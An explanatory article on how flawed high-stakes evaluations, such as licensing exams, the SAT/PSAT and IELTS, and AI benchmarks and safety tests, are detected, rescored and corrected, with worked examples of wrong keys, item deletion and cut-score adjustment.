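# Remedies for a flawed evaluation after high-stakes decisions have been made on it

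## How a flawed evaluation leads to a wrong decision

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a high-stakes test roughly as one whose results have important, direct consequences for the people or institutions involved. Medical licensing exams, language tests for visas and school-leaving exams are examples. Some evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) models now have similarly important consequences. Developers and their customers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and developers run safety tests before deciding whether to release a model.

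Sometimes a defect in such an evaluation is found only after people have acted on the results. By then some candidates are already practising and others have lost a year or a job offer. Whoever ran the evaluation must work out the correct results, then decide what to do about the licences, refusals or releases based on the old ones. Remedies range from deleting one question to testing everyone again, and the choice depends largely on where the fault arose.

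### From response to decision

An imaginary licensing exam has 100 multiple-choice questions. Each scored question is called an item, and the option a candidate marks is the response. A scoring program compares each response with the key, which is the answer that counts as correct. Each match earns one point, and the total is the raw score.

Raw scores from two versions of an exam cannot be compared directly, because one version may be harder. Testing organisations therefore convert them to scaled scores on a common scale. The conversion depends on equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty, which often relies on anchor items that appear in both versions. A raw score of 60 on one version might become a scaled score of 500, while 57 would be enough on a slightly harder version. If the licensing board has set the passing score at 500, it licenses a candidate who scores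 60 raw points on the first version.

Even a faultless exam measures imperfectly. Reliability, as ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* explains it, is the tendency of scores to stay consistent from one testing occasion to another when the candidates' knowledge has not changed. (ETS, the Educational Testing Service, is a large American testing organisation.) The standard error of measurement expresses the remaining inconsistency in points: it is the typical distance between a person's observed score and the average that person would get over many repeated tests. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give the usual formula:

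standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation (the spread of the candidates' scores) of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. A candidate whose long-run average is 62 could easily score 59 on a given day. According to Lee and Harris, studies have consistently found that classification errors are larger near the passing score, where small faults in the exam can also change who passes.

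### What a fault does at each step

Allalouf's *Quality Control Procedures in the Scoring, Equating, and Reporting of Test Scores* divides this work into 11 steps, from gathering background data on the candidates to documenting the finished process. Each step depends heavily on the one before, so an early mistake can make the reported scores wrong even when several later calculations are done correctly.

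An evaluation can go wrong before anyone marks an answer. Answer sheets go missing, a power cut erases part of a computerised test, or a scanner reads a faint pencil mark as a blank. Staff can reread the answers if the paper or keyboard record survives, but otherwise part of the evidence is permanently lost.

When a sitting is disrupted, for example because the software freezes or builders start drilling next door, the recorded answers are genuine but partly reflect the noise or the lost minutes. The disruption can also affect the scores of candidates elsewhere, because equating assumes that everyone sat the test under the same conditions. In the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Quality Control*, Allalouf (2011) advises analysts with an unexplained equating problem to check that assumption and, if it fails, to estimate how much the different conditions mattered.

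The answer key may also list the wrong option, or an item may have two defensible answers, or none. A wrong key takes a point from everyone who knew the answer and gives one to everyone who chose the option it lists. An ambiguous item hurts only the candidates who picked the defensible answer that the key omits. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six years of exams at a medical faculty in Bangkok. Staff there had corrected only 81 of 14,238 items (0.6%), but a quarter of the exams (59 of 236) contained at least one of them. Multiple right answers accounted for 46.9% of the corrections and wrong keys for 40.7%.

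A wrong key often shows up in the item's discrimination, which measures how strongly success on the item goes with a high score on the test. Srisomsak and colleagues calculate it as

discrimination = (M₁ − M₀) / SD × √(p × q)

where M₁ and M₀ are the average total scores of the candidates who got the item right and wrong according to the key, SD is the standard deviation of the total scores, and p and q are the proportions of candidates in those two groups. Suppose that 30% of candidates chose the keyed option and averaged 58 on the exam, while the other 70% averaged 66. With a standard deviation of 10, the discrimination is about −0.37. Stronger candidates are "failing" the item, and the likeliest explanation is that they are right and the key is wrong. Ambiguous items are harder to spot, because able candidates may divide between two good answers and leave the figure looking ordinary.

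A bad conversion harms candidates whose answers the program read and marked correctly. Allalouf's examples include a single wrong row in the conversion table, a table that belongs to another test, and two programs that round 1.5 in opposite directions. One wrong row affects only the people with that raw score, but if it is the row at the passing score, it may change the decision for all of them. A wrong table can affect everybody, and so can a programming error. *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say* (Galley, 2003) describes one that gave about 250,000 American students incorrect results in 1999.

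Errors can also occur after scoring. An expert panel may set the passing score by a poor method, so that accurate scores lead to wrong decisions, or the testing organisation may send a correct report to the wrong institution.

An exam free of all these faults can still measure the wrong thing. Psychometricians, who specialize in the statistics of testing, call the ability that a test should measure its construct. NCME distinguishes construct underrepresentation, where the test misses important parts of that ability, from construct-irrelevant variance, where something else affects the scores, such as verbal skill in an arithmetic test. Badly written questions are a common source of construct-irrelevant variance. For *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005), three raters who had not seen the students' results sorted the items of four medical-school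 exams into standard items and flawed items, which broke accepted rules of question writing. The pass rate was 53% on the standard items and 47% on the flawed ones. The gap ranged from −1 to 35 percentage points, with a median of 3.5. The flaws had little effect on reliability, so an examiner cannot defend a disputed result by pointing to a high reliability figure.

An evaluation can go wrong without exceptional carelessness. According to Allalouf, the most common causes are that an organisation has no professional standards, does not follow or update the ones it has, or has not settled who is responsible for a step. Time pressure adds to the problem, since universities, candidates and managers all want scores quickly. Galley reported a Boston College count in which known errors by the testing industry rose from one in 1976 to 14 in 1999. That count probably overstates the decline in quality,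 because more tests were being given and people were examining scores more closely.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a favourable decision that a sound evaluation would not have led to, and a false fail is an unfavourable decision that it would not have led to. The testing literature usually calls them false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the answer key for the imaginary exam lists B for item 37, although the right answer is C, and the passing score is equivalent to 60 raw points. Ten candidates near that score might fare as follows.

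| Candidate | Answer to item 37 | Score with wrong key | Score with right key | Decision taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 62 | 61 | Pass | Unaffected |
| 2 | C | 61 | 62 | Pass | Unaffected |
| 3 | B | 60 | 59 | Pass | False pass |
| 4 | C | 60 | 61 | Pass | Unaffected |
| 5 | A | 60 | 60 | Pass | Unaffected |
| 6 | C | 59 | 60 | Fail | False fail |
| 7 | C | 59 | 60 | Fail | False fail |
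| 8 | B | 59 | 58 | Fail | Unaffected |
| 9 | C | 59 | 60 | Fail | False fail |
| 10 | C | 58 | 59 | Fail | Unaffected |

The wrong key changes nine of the ten scores but only four of the decisions. It makes no practical difference to a candidate with 80 points.

The one-point correction matters even though the standard error of measurement is four points. The wrong key would take a point from candidate 6 every time, and the examiners know that it did. Chance error averages out over repeated tests, and nobody can tell whether it raised or lowered a given person's score. Correcting the key removes the known error but not the chance error, so candidate 6 might still have scored 57 or 63 on another version, and the corrected score of 60 does not prove competence.

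The two kinds of wrong decision harm different people. A false fail denies the candidate a career step and society a competent professional. Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re sits* points out that a false pass in medicine can put patients at risk. ETS notes that changing the decision rule can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. For example, lowering the passing score reduces false fails but increases false passes. Correcting a wrong answer key doesn't necessarily involve this trade-off, and in the table it removes errors of both kinds.

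### Which remedy can repair which fault

The least expensive remedies are forms of rescoring, which means computing new scores from the original responses without testing again. Examiners can correct a wrong or incomplete answer key, remove an item that has no right answer, or give every candidate the point for that item. If the conversion from raw to scaled scores was wrong, they can redo the equating and issue new scaled scores. Rescoring works only if the organisation kept the original responses and those responses still carry information about what the candidates can do, so it can't help a candidate who missed a third of the exam because of a fire alarm.

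When some information is missing, examiners may be able to compensate. They can lower the passing score to offset a fault that made the exam harder for everyone by about the same amount, though this is a crude remedy for a fault that affected only some candidates. If data were lost or a sitting was interrupted, they can fill modest gaps by imputation, which estimates the score of a missing answer from the candidate's other answers.

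Retesting produces new evidence. It is useful when an exam sitting was so badly disrupted that the old responses are of little use. It can also help when the original test measured the wrong ability, provided that the new test measures the right one. For AI models, benchmark maintainers can correct the items and answer keys, or withdraw the benchmark if its faults are too serious to fix. Evaluators can repeat a safety evaluation if its tasks or testing conditions were defective.

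These remedies address what the score should have been, but they do not settle what to do about the decision based on it. When colleges received corrected scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, in 2006, they still had to weigh them against the rest of each application. Education Week (2006) reported that Rutgers University admitted seven more students. An authority may reverse a decision, let it stand, or pay compensation. ETS agreed to pay compensation in an $11.1 million settlement over wrong teacher-licensing scores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standardized Tests Don’t Always Make the Grade*. An authority may also adopt a hold-harmless rule, under which a correction can improve a person's result but never worsen it. In the table, such a rule would give licences to candidates 6, 7 and 9 and let candidate 3 keep one. The ITC guidelines recommend deciding in advance how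 to handle mistakes discovered after release, before anyone knows who stands to gain.

### How evaluations of AI models compare

An AI benchmark follows much the same chain. The items are tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. The key is often an automatic test that checks the model's output, and the raw score is typically the share of tasks solved. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes the resemblance to classical testing as superficial. Psychometricians model the behaviour of each item, whereas benchmark builders tend to assume that a large enough collection will represent the ability as a whole. *Position* (2023) points out that items are not equally informative, so plain accuracy can shift when evaluators use a different subset of them. Deleting faulty items may therefore change a ranking for reasons besides the fault.

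These faults also have counterparts in tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous test. Success on the task must correspond to having the ability being tested, and a pass from the grader must correspond to success on the task. An automatic test that accepts broken software violates the second condition and has the same effect as a wrong answer key. A task that a model can complete by a shortcut violates the first, which is a construct problem because the model can succeed without the ability being tested.

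Gaps in coverage may matter more for safety than faulty items do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities in the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the law, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers may test for these privately, but rescoring the public benchmarks could not supply the missing evidence.

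A flawed evaluation is easier to repair when it tested an AI model rather than a person, because evaluators can give the same model the same test again (a rerun) as often as they can afford. The model does not tire, and it does not remember the first attempt unless someone has stored it or trained the model on it. However, the developer may have changed or retired the version that took the original test. The new score can also be as misleading as the old one if the model was exposed to benchmark tasks or solutions during training, a problem called contamination.

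Flawed licensing exams and flawed safety tests also affect different people. A nurse who fails a licensing exam knows about the decision and can challenge it, and the ITC guidelines call for giving test takers that opportunity. When a faulty safety test leads a developer to release a dangerous model, the harm falls on users and bystanders, who may not know the model was tested.

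## Finding the flaw and measuring how many results it changed

Organisations usually learn of a fault from a few results that look wrong. Before choosing a remedy, they have to find the cause and work out whose results it changed. The people who come forward first are rarely representative of everyone affected.

### How flaws come to light

Candidates are often the first to notice a bad question. They argue about it outside the exam hall, or ask for a re-mark when a result looks too low. Complaints are less likely to reveal faults in the scoring program, which candidates cannot inspect. They also come mostly from people who did badly, because someone who expected to fail and passed has little reason to complain.

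An unusual pass rate is another warning sign. Suppose 60% of candidates normally pass an exam and 1,000 people sit it this year. Chance alone would typically move the pass rate by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 50% needs another explanation. This year's candidates may be weaker. Anchor items, which earlier candidates also answered, help to check this. If this year's group does as well on them as last year's did, but far fewer people pass, the conversion table or the passing score is the more likely cause.

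Sometimes the share of candidates who answer one anchor item correctly falls, for example from 70% to 55%, while the other anchor items hold steady. Somebody may have reworded the item or entered the wrong answer key. If an item has leaked, the share tends to rise instead. Examiners used anchor items to find the wrong results in a UK physicians' exam.

Analysts can also look for items with negative discrimination, but badly written items can pass this check. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that items with writing errors or shortcuts had higher discrimination than other items when AI models answered them.

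### Screening the pattern of responses

When an evaluation has thousands of items, experts can't review them all by hand, so analysts use the responses to decide which items experts should check first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such screening method. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 for each correct response and a 0 for each incorrect one.

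Benchmark reports usually summarise a model by its total or average score. Truong and colleagues show that if the total really captures everything the responses reveal about ability, the chance of a correct response must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in psychometrics:

probability of a correct response = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every item. Models that succeed on one item should therefore tend to succeed on any other, so the correlation between two items should not be negative. The screen calculates each item's average correlation with the rest and ranks the items for experts to check, starting with the lowest average.

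The experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50, hence the paper's "up to 84%". This figure is the screen's precision, the share of flagged items that are really flawed. It does not measure sensitivity, the share of all flawed items that the screen caught. An earlier review of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid. In a benchmark with 88 flawed items, 42 correct hits would leave 46 undiscovered. The total is also uncertain, because the new screen led an expert to 16 invalid GSM8K items that the earlier review had missed.

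Some of the flaws were in the grading. For one GSM8K problem about the total cost of some popsicles and ice creams, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who read only the question and the answer key would have missed this.

The screen can also flag an item that isn't flawed but tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. The screen also needs varied respondents, but AI models are fewer and more alike than human candidates. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

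Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, took a similar approach with 114 models and seven benchmarks. For each item, they fit two curves that relate a model's ability to its chance of matching the answer key. One curve approaches 100% for the strongest models and the other approaches zero. If the second fits better, the strongest models tend to disagree with the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys according to reference labels that an AI model compiled from several strong models' judgements. These labels are not a fully independent check, because a mistake that strong models share could cause an item to be flagged and also make the flag appear correct.

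Neither method can extract much information from an item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and separately examined the ones that every model got wrong.

### Audits by AI models

An AI model can also look for faults by reading the test itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare four parts of each task: the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the computing environment. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction was to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The grading script checked for ordinary drug names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

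The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects of this sort, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks. Tu and colleagues separately tested five AI models on a biology benchmark in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems, and together the models identified 83.3% of them. An audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15, so cost is no longer much of a reason to skip one.

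Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an automated system to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where graders often have to judge open-ended answers. When reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The 25.7% figure therefore probably overstates the share of tasks in which the system correctly identified a major problem.

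The system also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, had identified independently. It did flag two tasks that OpenAI had criticised when it stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Such findings show where to look, but someone still has to repair the answer key or grader and rescore the responses to learn how many results were wrong.

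### The IELTS marking errors

The number of results a flaw changed can depend heavily on what one counts, as the International English Language Testing System (IELTS) shows. Universities, employers and immigration authorities around the world use this English test. It reports a band from 0 to 9, in half-band steps, for each of four skills and for the test overall. Many organisations require a minimum band in each skill as well as overall, so one wrong skill band can affect a decision even when the overall band is right.

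From August 2023 to September 2025, a computer program incorrectly marked some listening and reading answers in IELTS tests taken on screen. The fullest account is *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) by Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England. Cambridge English is the University of Cambridge body that develops and awards IELTS. The fault affected four types of question in which candidates choose words from a list to fill gaps in a sentence. The test platform sometimes passed the answer keys to the marking program in the wrong order. The program also gave zero for some correct answers because they contained accents or similar marks, which it should have ignored.

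Cambridge English found the errors only when it installed a fix to its error-monitoring system. Checking average scores would hardly have helped, because the later corrections raised the average overall band across all tests from those two years by about one-thousandth of a band.

| What Ofqual counted | Number |
|---|---:|
| Tests processed in the period | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with an incorrect mark | 93,865 |
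| Tests with a changed component or overall result | 63,216 |
| People with a changed result | 62,794 |
| Corrections to the overall band | 21,717 |
| Tests with a changed level on the European language scale | 2,740 |
| Known cases in which visa eligibility was affected | 4 |

Of about 7.7 million tests, 93,865 were marked incorrectly. Ofqual's press release calls these "responses", but the penalty notice makes clear that they are tests. About a third needed no change of result, because the corrected marks led to the same bands. IELTS told the public that over 99% of tests were unaffected. That is true if "affected" means that the result changed, since 99.2% of results stayed the same, but only 98.8% of tests had no marking error.

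Of the 21,717 corrections to overall bands, 20,602 were upward and 1,115 downward. Two raised the band by a full point, and the rest changed it by half a point. It makes sense that most were upward, because a wrong answer key usually denies a mark to more people than it wrongly gives one to, and the fault with accents could only lower a score.

The effect on visas is harder to establish. The wrong results included 1,108 from the secure version of the test that the UK accepts for visa applications, and 279 of those changed level on the European scale. Ofqual points out that people who took the secure test did not necessarily use the result for a visa. Cambridge English consulted immigration authorities in several countries and identified four people, out of all 62,794, whose eligibility had been affected by the wrong result. All four later retook the test and met the requirement.

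The real number of cases may be higher than the four found. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' reliance on the results, but it warned that nobody could fully verify how far they had relied on them. A candidate who missed a university's requirement by half a band may never have applied, and so would not appear in any admissions record.

Cambridge English told Ofqual about the fault on 8 September 2025. Later that month it proposed raising every result that was too low, but lowering inflated results only in selected cases. Ofqual objected that an awarding body should normally correct all affected results. In October, after consulting immigration authorities, licensing bodies and universities, Cambridge English agreed to correct them all. It emailed the candidates in November and December.

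Everyone with a changed result could choose a refund or a free resit. Cambridge English also refunded people who had paid to have a wrong result reviewed or to retake one skill because of it. In all, 26,246 people received refunds and 1,145 took a free resit. Cambridge English upheld 24 of 270 complaints. It accepted that 19 of the complaints concerned missed opportunities, but upheld only two of these and paid compensation.

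In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000. The organisation had already spent more than £6 million on putting things right. An independent audit had traced the fault to a modernisation programme that began in 2019 and had inadequate design checks and testing. Ofqual also took into account that Cambridge English had promised improvements in 2020 after earlier problems with marking and answer keys. The organisation must report to Ofqual on its latest improvements until October 2027.

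### The bias of auditing only failures

Cambridge English found the 1,115 inflated overall results because it looked for scores that were too high as well as too low. If it had investigated only complaints about low scores, it would probably have missed most of the inflated results. AI developers can miss inflated scores in the same way if they check only the tasks that a model failed.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Reviewers examine only the 40 failures, find that 20 of those tasks are broken, and remove them, which raises the score to 60/80, or 75%. If they had also examined the passes and found 12 invalid, they would have removed those tasks too, and the score would be 48/68, or 71%. With 30 invalid passes, it would be 30/50, or 60%, the same as the original score. Removing failed tasks raises any score above zero, so the rise is not evidence that the reviewers judged the tasks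 correctly.

The calculation also depends on why the passes were invalid. If the 12 tasks were sound but the grader accepted unfinished work, the tasks should stay in the total and their passes should count as failures. The corrected score would then be 48/80, or 60%, the same as at the start.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 150 failed runs from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. They concluded that 23 of the failures (15.3%) were wrong verdicts. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a valid result, and in the other seven the task was broken. One broken task, for example, required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. They sampled no successful runs and acknowledge that their audit cannot estimate how many passes were false, so their figure is not enough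 to correct a model's overall score.

False passes can be more common than false fails. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for both errors in three benchmarks for simulated robots. They found 61 defects in the programs that decide whether a robot has succeeded. Forty of these defects led to false passes and 21 to false fails. One program gave credit for shaking a bottle when the robot had only lifted it three centimetres. Another required two bottles to end up at the centre of the table, although the instruction only said to pick them up.

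The balance between false passes and false fails varied widely. RoboCasa365 had 17 defects that produced false passes and one that produced false fails, while RoboDojo had three that produced false passes and nine that produced false fails. One defect may affect many runs or none. To measure the effect on results, Song and colleagues repaired the programs and applied the old and new versions to the same recorded runs. For a given robot-control model, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of runs.

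Some benchmarks have a built-in bias toward mislabelled items, because their creators keep the items that existing models get wrong. The creators want difficult items, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have rechecked twice. In one recheck, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong.

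The images that every classifier got wrong contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. An auditor who checked only those images would find many errors quickly but miss most of them. For each of the remaining wrong labels, at least one classifier had given the same wrong answer and received credit for it. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models, which could be a sign of contamination.

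Guo then rescored models on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo added the correct labels but kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. This rescoring still counted wrong answers as correct if they matched the old labels. A stricter rescoring accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, and excluded pictures with no object from ImageNet's categories. On the remaining images, the same model's accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the uncertainty range for that change included zero.

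Despite the more generous scores, the models stayed in nearly the same order. On a sample from the whole benchmark, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original and corrected orders was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Ignoring ties, about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. The correction usually wouldn't change a developer's conclusion about which of two models is better, but it could change whether a model meets the minimum score for release, depending on whether the auditors had also checked the passes.

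## Removing, rekeying or crediting flawed questions

Once reviewers confirm that an exam item is flawed, they can rescore it by correcting the key, accepting more than one answer, giving every candidate the point, or deleting the item. The choice can determine whether a candidate near the passing score passes.

### Who gains and who loses

Correcting the key suits an item that has one right answer but was keyed to a wrong one. People who gave the wrong answer then lose the points they received for it, so some who had passed may now fail. Under the *Post Examination Review* (2019) of Burrell College of Osteopathic Medicine, an American medical school, staff correct the key "even if the change results in a failing score".

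Accepting several answers suits an item with more than one defensible answer. Nobody loses a point, but candidates who chose the original answer gain nothing, which can hurt them if they are competing for limited places. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* describes an item from October 1980 that asked which row of numbers contained the square of one integer and the cube of a different one. The intended row contained 9 (3²) and 8 (2³). A student pointed out that another row contained 4 and 8, and 4 is the square of −2. In New York State, rescoring raised 20,000 of 87,000 scores, and 40 to 50 more students won state scholarships.

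If an item has no defensible answer, perhaps because a picture was missing, examiners can delete it or credit everyone. Crediting everyone takes no points away, but it raises the scores of people who showed no knowledge. Deletion takes a point from each candidate who had earned one. *Development of Standardized Guidelines for Post-Exam Adjustments in Medical Education Assessment* (Sari, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student with 7 correct answers out of 10. If examiners delete an item the student got right, the score becomes 6 out of 9, or 66.7%, and the student fails an exam with a 70% threshold. A classmate who also had 7 points but missed that item rises to 7 out of 9, or 77.8%.

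The UNT Health Science Center in Texas points out in its advice to instructors that the effect shrinks as the exam gets longer. On a 100-item exam, the student with 70 points would drop only to 69 out of 99, or 69.7%, but that would be enough to fail if the threshold were exactly 70%.

In 1982 the College Board, which owns the SAT, removed a flawed question from scoring. The question asked how many turns a small circle makes as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The intended answer was three, which would be right for a straight line of the same length, but rolling around the circle adds a fourth turn, and four was not among the options. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), some scores would change by up to 10 points on the scale of 200 to 800. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor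 Too Many?*, later found that the problem could be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference. An observer who turns with the line between the two centres counts only three turns. Students who answered "three" therefore had some justification, and removing the question took away their point.

Deletion also caused a dispute over the 2002 PSAT, the preliminary version of the SAT that helps decide who receives National Merit scholarships. Students had to find the error, if any, in a sentence that began "Toni Morrison's genius enables her to create novels". ETS, which wrote the test, considered the sentence correct. A Maryland teacher, Kevin Keegan, cited grammar books that forbid "her" to refer back to a possessive such as "Morrison's". As Li (2003) reported in *PSAT scores raised to fix error*, the College Board deleted the item and changed only the scores that improved,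 a hold-harmless rule. Almost 500,000 scores rose. Keegan objected that students who had chosen the answer those grammar books supported still received no point. Deletion treated them the same as students whose answers no grammar book supported, so if both answers were defensible, accepting both would have been more accurate.

Examiners seem to prefer to keep a flawed item when they can find a defensible answer. In the Bangkok exams that Srisomsak and colleagues reviewed, staff credited everyone for only six of the 81 corrected items and deleted four. Sari and colleagues also recommend keeping such items, because a repaired item still provides evidence about what candidates know. Burrell's stricter policy is to delete items that turn out to have several correct answers.

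Sari and colleagues wrote their guidelines for a medical school at Texas A&M University, where staff had often credited everyone when students questioned an item. Staff once gave full credit for a completely wrong answer because so many students had chosen it. After the school adopted the guidelines, adjustments fell from 68 in the autumn of 2023 to 39 a year later. The drop may partly reflect better questions, and it does not show that the remaining 39 adjustments were right. The guidelines also let staff remove an item from the total if fewer than 30% of students answer it correctly, even when reviewers find no problem with it, and let the students who got it right keep the point as a bonus. This option is hard to justify, because a sound item can simply be difficult.

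### The pyramid question

The most famous case of an unexpected answer comes from question 44 of the October 1980 PSAT, which showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. All the triangular faces were equilateral and the same size. Students had to say how many faces would remain exposed if a triangular face of one pyramid were placed exactly on a triangular face of the other.

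The intended answer was seven, because the pyramids have four and five faces and joining them hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old from Florida, answered five. TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reported that he had 48 of the 50 questions marked right and built a model to prove that this one should count too. At two of the edges where the pyramids meet, a face of one lies flat against a face of the other. The angle between faces is about 70.5° in the four-faced pyramid and about 109.5° between adjacent triangles in the five-faced one, which adds up to exactly 180°. Each of these two pairs therefore forms a single face, leaving five faces in total.

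ETS accepted the answer and raised almost 250,000 of the 830,000 scores. News reports mention only increases, so students who had answered seven apparently kept their point. A corrected key would have taken that point away, because Lowen's argument shows that seven is wrong for the solid in the picture.

Lawrence Denenberg, a Harvard graduate student in applied mathematics, then proposed a third answer, eight, which was among the options. Placing one pyramid inside the other leaves eight exposed faces. In The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, an ETS spokesman agreed that eight was also correct but refused to rescore the test again, because it was not meant for "math professors or graduate students". The first revision had already cost $110,000 in postage and other expenses.

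ETS had a reasonable argument that a key should cover the answers a competent candidate could reach from the question as written, and that few teenagers would picture one solid inside the other. But ETS could not tell why any student had chosen eight, and an unnamed official admitted that nothing in the question ruled out that reading. The refusal would have been easier to defend if ETS had published a rule about defensible answers before anyone knew how many scores were at stake.

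Statistical analysis would not have exposed the mistake. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, analysed the responses of almost all 830,000 students and found no sign of it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Daniel in the examiners' den*, Lowen could challenge the key only because ETS had let students see the answers for the first time. According to Math Lair, ETS had used the same question on a 1979 SAT. ETS raised the scores of students who had taken that test as juniors but not of those who had taken it as seniors, presumably because colleges had already made their decisions about the seniors.

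### Why the passing score has to move

On many professional exams, the passing score is a sum of judgments about individual items, so changing one item affects the standard as well as the candidates' scores. The usual procedure is the Angoff method, which Zieky and Perie describe in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and each judge estimates the chance that this person would answer each item correctly. Judges who find probabilities awkward can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly.

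The judges then compare their estimates. If these differ by more than about ten percentage points, a judge with one of the highest estimates and a judge with one of the lowest explain their reasons, and any judge may revise. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. The average or median of these scores across judges becomes the passing score.

Suppose a 100-item exam has a passing score of 60, and the panel estimated that a borderline candidate had a 0.7 chance of answering a flawed item correctly. If the examiners delete the item, a borderline candidate should score 0.7 points less, so the passing score should fall to 59.3. If they credit everyone, a borderline candidate is certain to get the point instead of having a 0.7 chance of it, so the passing score should rise by 0.3, to 60.3.

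Three candidates scored close to the cutoff. A scored 60 with credit for the flawed item, B scored 60 without it, and C scored 59 without it.

| | Item deleted | Everyone credited |
|---|---|---|
| A's new score | 59 | 60 |
| B's new score | 60 | 61 |
| C's new score | 59 | 60 |
| Passing score left at 60 | B passes | A, B and C pass |
| Passing score adjusted exactly | 59.3: B passes | 60.3: B passes |
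| Adjusted and rounded to the nearest point | 59: A, B and C pass | 60: A, B and C pass |
| Adjusted and rounded up | 60: B passes | 61: B passes |

If the passing score stays at 60, the choice of treatment decides whether A and C pass. Deletion makes the exam 0.7 points harder to pass, and crediting everyone makes it 0.3 points easier. If the examiners adjust the passing score, crediting everyone raises both the passing score and each candidate's score by one point compared with deletion. The same candidates then pass under either treatment, provided that the examiners round both passing scores in the same way.

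Rounding the passing score can change who passes. Deleting the item gives an exact passing score of 59.3, which has the same effect as 60 because nobody can score 59.3. Rounding it to 59 lowers the standard by 0.3 and passes both A and C. Neither rule is obviously right, but examiners who choose one after seeing the scores are choosing which people to pass. They also need to keep the unrounded total behind the original passing score of 60. If that total had been 60.4, deletion would give 59.7, which rounds to 60.

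A fixed percentage makes part of this adjustment automatically. Sixty percent of 99 items is 59.4 points, close to the Angoff figure of 59.3. But it lowers the pass mark by the same amount for every deleted item, whatever the item's difficulty, so the error grows if examiners delete several easy or several hard ones. The other two treatments can also require an adjustment. Accepting a second answer makes an item easier for a borderline candidate, so the panel should rate it again. The panel should also rerate an item with a corrected key if the judges had the wrong answer in mind when they first rated it.

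*Setting the Pass Mark* (2026), from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which examines emergency doctors in the UK, describes an exam paper from which the college removed 3 of 180 items. On some exams, the college adds one standard error of measurement to the Angoff total, which makes a false pass less likely. After the removal, the Angoff total fell from 107.12 to 105.365 and the standard error from 5.72 to 5.70, so their sum fell from 112.84 to 111.065. The college lists the passing scores as 113 before the removal and 111 after it, and the pass rate rose from 24% to 27%.

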